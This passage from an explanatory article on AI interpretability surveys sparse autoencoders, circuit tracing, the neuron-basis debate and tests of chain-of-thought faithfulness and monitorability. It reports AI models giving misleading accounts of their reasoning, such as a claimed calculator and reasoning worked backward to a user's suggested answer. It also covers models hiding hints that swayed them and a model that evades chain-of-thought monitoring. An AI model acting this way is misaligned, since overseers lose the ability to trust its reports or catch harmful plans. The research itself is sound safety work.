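The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original and rebuilt lists. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries at once. The researcher chooses λ, the weight of the penalty, and fixes the length of every pattern dᵢ at 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by using long patterns with tiny strengths.

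In the four-neuron example, a cat produces the activity (1, 1, 0, 0). A dictionary with one entry per neuron can rebuild this exactly with two entries of strength 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with a cat entry, whose pattern points equally along neurons 1 and 2, can rebuild it with that entry alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is smaller, so training favours the cat entry. The penalty also makes the rebuilt activity slightly too weak. With λ at 0.2, the sum of the reconstruction error and the penalty is lowest when the cat entry has a strength of 1.31.

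The autoencoder is trained without labels for concepts such as "cat", so its entries don't come with names. Researchers, or language models they use, look at the texts or images that activate an entry most strongly and give it a name. The name is a hypothesis that researchers still have to test.

In practice, an autoencoder's reconstruction of a language model's activity loses a good deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace the activity at one layer with a reconstruction, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was true even of the best autoencoders of the time. Tracing a computation through many layers requires inserting many autoencoders, which may make the predictions even worse.

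### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a direct association between the two cities, or it could have first inferred that Dallas is in Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit that produces the answer.

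The researchers used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It predicts the output of the model's neurons from their input, using a small selection from about 30 million features. For this one sentence, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final word, and grouped similar features by hand. In the diagram they produced, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for naming a capital, and the model answered "Austin". The diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both routes.

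The diagram describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, and that imitation could be wrong, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the model itself. They suppressed the Texas features and added the California features from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas should not have produced the capital of California. They repeated the experiment with other places, including the Byzantine Empire, for which the model answered "Constantinople".

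This is good evidence that the Texas features carry information about the state and that the model uses this information to choose a capital. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the model's usual confidence in "Austin" comes from this route and how much from the direct link. For places other than American states, changing the answer sometimes required a stronger intervention, and a strong intervention may work through connections that the model seldom uses. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to the words it does, because it takes as given the attention weights, which determine how information passes from one word to another.

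An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may contain a second circuit that does the same job, as the three-neuron lending network did.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The circuits they published, including those for rhyming and adding numbers, therefore come from the successful cases. Anthropic also reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

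### Checks on sparse autoencoders

If autoencoder features show what a network has learned, a network that has learned nothing should not have good ones. Thomas Heap and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters. They then had a language model describe each feature and scored how well the descriptions predicted where the feature would be active. The random networks scored about as well as trained ones. This can happen because a random network still passes on information about which word it received, and an autoencoder can find features for individual words in that information. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned. The scrambling test for heat maps had revealed the same weakness in guided backpropagation.

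Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random seeds. With dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on the language model Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. The other 70% may still be meaningful, because if the model has millions of features, each dictionary might contain a different selection of them. But a researcher can't treat one dictionary as the list of the model's concepts. If a search finds no feature for deception, that training run may just not have produced one.

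In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training data. Linear probes, which are small classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity, did this almost perfectly. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did worse, and the team lowered the priority of its autoencoder research. The result is most relevant to people who know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it, since a probe needs both. Autoencoders were also meant to reveal things nobody had thought to look for, which the comparison did not test.

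### The cat-and-car neuron, reconsidered

Researchers had turned to autoencoders because neurons seemed too tangled to study directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged part of this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, finding that a language model's own neurons were as sparse a basis for circuits as autoencoder features. Then, on 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped find the cat-and-car neuron, published an essay arguing that he and his colleagues had misread it. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

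Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early evidence. He thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because almost any two things have something in common, and a description becomes somewhat more credible when it predicts the response to a third. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

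The 2020 study also described a car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as superposition. But to store cars this way, the network would need later neurons that recover the car feature from the combination of dog neurons, just as the next layer has to recover features from pairs of neurons in the four-neuron example. Cammarata says that nothing in InceptionV1 does this, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

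His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. He added architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated things, the mixing should have continued, since the number of neurons hadn't changed. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, he found neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but no arbitrary mixtures. He judged for himself which neurons were easy to interpret, and he studied an image classifier much smaller than a leading language model.

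For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He estimates that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. To see what a pole is, it helps to know how a neuron in a recent language model calculates its output:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the incoming activity, and g and u are lists of learned weights. SiLU stays close to zero for negative numbers and returns large positive numbers almost unchanged. The output a can be negative because the second factor can be negative. The neuron then adds a × v to the activity it passes on, where v is a fixed pattern. Positive and negative outputs therefore push the model in opposite directions, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole.

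He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron begins to detect additional, related features as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words, according to the essay as quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*.

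It is debatable whether the "do it yourself" neuron has one job. Its history makes the combination understandable, but anyone predicting when it will be active needs to know each branch, because they can't work out the third from the first. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

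### Why 1.7% and 90% can't be compared

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable. thezvi, who thinks the essay is important, warns that this figure and the new 90% don't measure the same thing. If so, comparing them doesn't show that the field solved most of the problem in three years.

The 2023 figure is for GPT-2 XL, an early model with 307,200 neurons. OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron, then measured how much of the variation in the neuron's activity the explanation could predict. The explanations predicted more than half of the variation for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. The 2026 figure is for a newer, much larger model. It counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron that responds positively to one subject and negatively to another can have one job at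 each pole. It also depends on a judgement about what counts as one job, and on how many of the weaker responses the auditor considers.

How a test treats weak responses can determine whether an explanation passes. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 whenever a text mentions the Titanic, which happens for one word in 200. For all other words, its output varies unpredictably around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The variance due to the Titanic is 0.005 × 0.995 × 10², or about 0.5, and the unexplained variance is about 1. An explanation that identifies every mention of the Titanic perfectly therefore accounts for only a third of the total variance, and fails a test that requires half. An auditor who looks only at the strongest responses would conclude that the neuron responds only to the Titanic.

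Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The margin of sampling error is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference from 1.7%. Better tools probably explain some of the difference, but the criterion also changed. To separate the two effects, someone would have to apply the 2023 test to new explanations of the same neurons.

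Cammarata writes that the percentage varies with the thresholds one sets, and that he put a number back into the essay because early readers felt lost without one. He intends it as a rough indication of how legible a network is, and thinks the question of why a neuron groups certain things together matters more.

### Tests with most of the neurons removed

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on impressions. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to send each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' outputs to zero, the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. They concluded that neurons have most of their effect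 when they are strongly active, which is also when people find them easiest to describe.

A 2.9% rise in loss is small, but it may matter more than it sounds. Bushnaq points out that the same rise is much worse for a model that already predicts well, because the last improvements take the most training.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong responses by the circuits it took part in. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. They had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then filled in values that a model had guessed from the description.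 For strong responses, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The repair test is the most informative, because the description has to predict the neuron's output word by word, and any errors affect the model's predictions. The 95% is easier to achieve, because a description only has to mention Colorado to distinguish a passage about Colorado from a random one, and it could omit something else the neuron occasionally responds to. One of the paper's examples is a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes, and the paper acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic.

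testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that results like these depend on the texts the researchers used. People want to understand models mainly in order to anticipate odd behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the post proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts, and patterns that a model has to pick up from the prompt itself. It also suggests asking whether an explanation is more informative than just reading the prompt. A neuron that is active when a text mentions Colorado doesn't tell an engineer much that she couldn't see for herself.

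*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 contributes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this neuron would see two unrelated subjects, but its contribution is the same in both. In the paper's samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

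They also studied how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make it get a fact wrong, as critics of single-neuron research would expect, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons that are each interpretable.

The sparsity figures in the Goodfire paper all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep active per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many active neurons. The number needed also rose in the other three families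 of dense models, which have no separate experts.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

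At one second per description, a person would need about 79 hours to read descriptions of all the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token. People who think larger models are easier to explain and people who think they are harder can both cite this study, because larger models use a smaller share of their neurons at a time, but a complete account of what they do gets longer.

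The study also qualifies the Goodfire result. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% of the selected experts' neurons in the original test. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai has not repeated that check on Goodfire's model and has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% claim.

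### From labelled neurons to a complete account

Even if Cammarata is right that people can describe nearly every neuron, they still need to know how the neurons work together. In the small lending network, the three neurons output A for a low income, B for large debts, and A + B, so each has a clear label. The network refuses applicants when the outputs add up to at least a set threshold. If the threshold is 1, it refuses anyone with either problem, but if the threshold is 3, it refuses only people with both. The labels are the same in both cases, so nobody could use them to tell an applicant whether paying off her debts would help.

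Nanda has a similar objection about completeness. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Harmless labels for two neurons don't rule out a harmful use of the combination, and there are far too many combinations to check one by one.

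Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gave a much lower figure than Cammarata's, writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This need not contradict Cammarata's 90%, which counts neurons whose main function somebody can name, while Hilton's figure covers how much of the whole computation anybody understands. Neither figure is based on an agreed measure of understanding, and Hilton's seems to be an informal estimate.

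The same difficulty affects autoencoders. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption that a long enough list of features would completely describe a model. If a model also does things that don't break down into nameable features, a longer list won't include them, whether it lists neurons or dictionary items.

### Full understanding or useful tools

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for complete mechanisms was misguided. They compared neural networks to complex systems such as the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following individual molecules. They saw no reason to expect that a terabyte-sized model could be summarized briefly enough for a person to grasp. One of their examples was a Google DeepMind study of how a language model answers multiple-choice questions. After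 long effort, the researchers found an apparently sensible mechanism, but changing the letters that labelled the answers showed that it was only a partial explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended working from the top down, by finding broad patterns of internal activity that correspond to something like honesty and learning to control them.

If Cammarata's findings hold up, the parts of a network are more orderly than Hendrycks and Hiscott assumed, which weakens some of this argument. The findings do little about the problem of length, because a person can't remember 286,000 descriptions, however clear each one is. Cammarata hopes to get around this by having AI agents run experiments on a very large scale. He also thinks that understanding accumulates as in a crossword, where every solved word constrains the others, so explaining a whole network could be easier than explaining only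 the parts that matter most. He suggests that this might be most of what people need, but calls that claim highly speculative.

Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher who studies language models, has defended interpretability against sceptics. One of his main arguments is that behavioural tests can't provide assurance about inputs nobody has tried. For example, a program might decide whether a number written in words is even by looking up the last word in a list, and answer "odd" if the word isn't there. It could pass thousands of tests and still get "three dozen" wrong. A tester would have to think of typing "dozen", but anyone who read the program would see the problem.

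This argument for looking inside models doesn't commit Potts to any particular method. He co-wrote AxBench, a 2025 comparison in which prompting steered a model's behaviour better than sparse autoencoders did, but the title of a later paper states that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Cammarata didn't persuade him either. Newsroom America reports that Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier.

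Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from complete reverse engineering in December 2025. They proposed starting with a concrete safety problem, choosing a task on which they could measure progress, and trying the simplest method first. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious aim in the same month, arguing that researchers who understand a mechanism have a better chance of predicting how it will behave in new circumstances. Both positions have merit. A probe for harmful requests can be useful even if nobody knows how the model recognises them. But people build probes for dangers they have already thought of, and they would need something closer to a complete account of the model to show that it has no other dangers.

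The two Anthropic researchers who found the "John" neuron also tested how useful neurons are for practical tasks when the explanation is incomplete. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by reading what activated them and what they contributed to the output, without further training or labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

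Shone and Dunlap applied the approach to "unlearning", in which developers try to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks, from a model. After unlearning, a model does worse on questions about the topic, but the lower score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

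## Asking a model to explain itself and checking the answer

Much of this work is still needed for language models, even though anyone can ask one why it gave an answer. The X-ray network could output only a probability, but a chatbot will justify a diagnosis in clear paragraphs and answer follow-up questions. It writes the justification as it writes everything else, by predicting which words should come next. Because its training text contains a vast number of explanations by people, the justification will usually be plausible, but its fluency is no evidence that it reflects how the model reached the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers such explanations unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and notes that models may give coherent but misleading reasons because they tend to agree with the user or make things up.

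### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers found a simple example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and the correct answer gives no reason to doubt that the model used it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the calculation that researchers traced inside the model. One path estimated the sum roughly, at about 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using features that act like entries in a memorised addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

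The same table entry was active in texts that didn't look like arithmetic. One was a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the model had to add 36 to 1959 to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that such features supply the last digit, but it doesn't prove that the model never carries, because the tracing method misses much of the computation.

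The mismatch can arise without any intention to deceive. The model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but no text showed it how to add internally, so training produced a different method for that.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained the sum after giving it. Many recent models write a chain of thought before they answer, which gives more reason to trust the explanation. A language model takes its own earlier words as input as it continues, so it can use a number from one step in the next. The chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation, though the model can also write steps that don't affect its answer.

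Anthropic's researchers found both accurate and inaccurate explanations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it first found the square root of 64, and its internal features included that step. On a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. In a third test, the user said they had worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8. Its written reasoning, however, started with the cosine and multiplied it by 5 to get 4.

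The researchers checked this by suggesting other answers. Each time, the model's reasoning on the cosine problem reached the suggested number, while its reasoning on the square root problem still reached the correct one. However, the researchers had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor reading an ordinary chain of thought usually lacks.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can also test a chain of thought without looking inside the model, by changing the answer that the question suggests. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this approach to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues to questions, such as a claim that an expert favoured a particular answer. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

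Later experiments turned this into a score. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the researcher counts it as influenced and checks whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint and found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the answers that the hint had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length isn't a sign of honesty. Models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more, but mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

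Young extended the test to 12 models whose parameters are public. The models answered 498 questions with and without hints, and 10,276 answers switched to the hinted option. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

Measuring how often models acknowledge a hint requires deciding what counts as acknowledgment, and Young did this in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, Young searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and had three other models vote on the cases the search missed. The table shows the acknowledgment rates for five of the models tested.

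| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models for faithfulness by one method and seventh by the other. A model might write that a professor favours option B, then present its choice of B as the result of its own analysis. The phrase search would count this as faithful, but a stricter judge might not. DeepSeek-R1's rate also differs greatly from the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the gap. A single percentage is therefore of little use without the wording of the hints and the judge's instructions.

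Acknowledgement rates also varied by type of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that models acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. The answer-key hints also included an instruction to use the information, which may have made models more likely to mention them.

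People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the gap suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. That may be too strong, since a final answer can leave out the hint because it is short.

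### Does silence about a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint leads a model to examine option B first, and the model then writes an argument for B that determines its answer. The text omits one cause but correctly describes another. On this view, the hint experiments measure how complete an explanation is in one respect. This still matters if an auditor needs to know about the missing cause, such as a stolen answer key.

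A model may also switch answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and recommends against treating one run as definitive. Young ran each question once without a hint, at a setting meant to minimise this variation. If a model could easily have given either of two answers without the hint, some of its switches may have happened by chance, and in those cases there was no influence from the hint for it to acknowledge.

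The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tested whether a model's explanations help other language models predict its answers. For every main model tested, the explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The result held for chains of thought too. Self-explanations can therefore contain useful information about a model's behaviour, even though they regularly leave out things that influenced it.

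### Reading a chain of thought for danger

Developers often need a chain of thought only to show a monitor, either a person or another model, whether the model is doing something dangerous, even if the account is incomplete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this property monitorability and distinguishes it from faithfulness. A chain of thought could omit many influences and still be monitorable, provided that whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, that reasoning appears in readable form. Missing reasoning is most worrying for actions that a model can plan without writing anything down.

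*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) uses three kinds of test. In the first, researchers change the prompt, see whether the model's behaviour changes, and check whether a monitor can infer the reason. In the second, they set a problem with only a few possible routes to a solution and check what the reasoning reveals about the route. In the third, they ask questions where they already know some property of the output, such as whether an action might be harmful, and have the monitor look for signs that this property affected the decision. DiffusionGemma did about as well as the corresponding Gemma model, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought and earlier research had found shorter ones harder to monitor.

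A newer model can be harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September, reports that monitorability decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions, but still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

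Some outside experts were more worried about Astra's design, which can send a network's internal activity through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models reasoned in a form that nobody could read, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

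### Planting both the rule and the explanation

An auditor who can't trust a model's own account may turn to the internal tools described earlier, but it is hard to tell how much they add. If an auditor can learn a model's rule just by asking, a tool may look useful without contributing anything. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by controlling both the rule a model follows and the explanation it gives.

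The researchers used three yes-or-no decisions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request violates a policy. Each case listed ten facts, such as a car's brand, year and price. They randomly generated a decision tree that used between one and four of these facts. A tree with two facts might approve Toyotas that cost less than $40,000 and BMWs that cost more. They then trained a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples until it followed the tree more than 95% of the time.

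Some models learned only to decide, while others also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". A third group made correct decisions but learned to justify them with a second tree that used entirely different facts. The researchers trained 20 models for each combination of decision, tree depth and type of explanation, or 720 in total.

An auditing agent, built from two larger language models, then received a model's decisions on ten random cases. One part of the agent guessed the rule, and the other used this guess to predict the model's decisions on 90 new cases. Some agents also received the output of one internal tool, or the model's own explanations. To get an explanation, the researchers started the model's reply with words such as "yes, because" and let it continue for ten tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with 90% margins of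 about two points either way.

| What the agent received | Models with no explanation training | Models trained to explain faithfully | Models trained to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten cases and the model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Ten cases and plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Ten cases and RelP scores | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ten cases and autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
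| Ten cases and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves faithfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that examines their internals. Without faithful explanations, gradients and RelP, a refinement of the gradient method, added about 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

The agent was wrong almost a fifth of the time even when the explanations were true. A tree with four facts has 16 branches, and ten cases can reveal at most ten of them. The ten-token limit would also have cut off many of the longer reasons. Misleading explanations did surprisingly little damage, perhaps because the agent could check them. If a model answers "yes, because tool access is enabled" in one case and "no, because tool access is enabled" in another, the stated reason can't be the whole rule.

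### Why gradients helped and autoencoders did not

RelP mainly helped the agent identify which facts mattered. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which is high only if the agent names most of the right facts and few wrong ones. For models without explanation training, RelP raised the score from 61.6% to 78.4%. The agent still had to work out the thresholds, such as the price at which a decision changes, so its predictions improved much less. With four facts in the tree, no method predicted more than about 61% of decisions correctly.

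The researchers also examined the tools' scores directly, using the five facts in the car decisions with only two possible values. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% for plain gradients, but no more than about 2% for the other tools in the comparison. Their scores mostly reflected what the text was about. For example, a feature for car brands can be active whenever a brand appears, whether or not the model uses it to decide.

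The gain from looking inside the network was also modest by another comparison. One program was given only the ten cases but assumed that the rule was a decision tree, so it generated many trees that fitted the cases and combined their votes. It scored between 76.3% and 78.5%, about the same as an agent with plain gradients, so knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as access to the network. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying to improve on RelP and gained only one or two points.

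### How much an internal reading can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the help that any internal tool can give. Let X be a new case and Y the model's decision on it. The auditor already has the labelled cases, D, and the model's explanation, V, and the tool supplies a reading, W. If she makes the best possible use of everything she has, then

accuracy with W − accuracy without W ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

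The term I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the reading reduces her uncertainty about the decision when she already knows the cases and the explanation.

Suppose she has no idea whether the model will answer yes or no, so she is right half the time. The reading then makes one answer 60% likely, and she is right 60% of the time. She has gained 0.020 units of information, on a scale where learning the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides 0.693. The most her accuracy could rise is the square root of half of 0.020, which is 0.10, or 10 percentage points, almost exactly the gain she achieved.

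If the explanation and the cases already determine every decision, I is zero, and even a perfect reading of the network can't improve the auditor's predictions. A test of internal tools therefore has to control for what the auditor could have learned by asking the model. The limit doesn't guarantee that a real auditor will benefit. In two of the three groups, the agent predicted slightly worse with circuit tracing than without it, although an ideal auditor could have ignored the unhelpful output.

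The experiments used a model with 2 billion parameters, far fewer than language models usually have. Its rules consisted of up to four labelled facts, unlike most of the rules that people worry about. The agent also couldn't choose which cases to examine. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail in such an easy setting are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. That is reasonable but not certain, because the autoencoders were built for the original Gemma 2 and may have lacked features for rules that the researchers added later. The researchers could train a model to explain itself truthfully only because they knew its rule, which developers of ordinary models don't.

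### Automated researchers and published answers

Language models can also explain other networks, which could save much human labour. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain attention heads and other components in six circuits that people had already analysed. An attention head selects earlier words and passes information from them to later positions. The system proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls per component. Another model, GPT-5, then judged whether the system's explanations matched the published ones.

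The system seemed competitive with human experts, but so did a simpler version that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. One of the six tasks involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for this task without showing it any data, it listed specific attention heads and their functions from memory. During the experiments, it hadn't mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. On another task, it could guess something close to the published algorithm without running an experiment.

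Haklay and colleagues tested how much the system relied on memory by mixing the experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance dropped sharply once more than about 70% of the results were scrambled, so memory can't explain all of the system's performance. At lower levels of scrambling, performance barely changed, which could mean either that the system remembered the answers or that it could still detect the real pattern.

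Sometimes the published explanation was doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The automated system didn't consistently find this pattern. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may fit the original task better than general text, but a system that repeated the label would score higher than one that reported the exceptions.

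As a partial remedy, the researchers proposed a test that doesn't need published explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their parameters should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how well an explainer had grouped the heads, on a scale from −1 to 1. The experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18, while the automated systems averaged close to zero. The swaps test the grouping but not the description, so a system could group two heads correctly and still be wrong about what they do.

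### What a correct prediction leaves open

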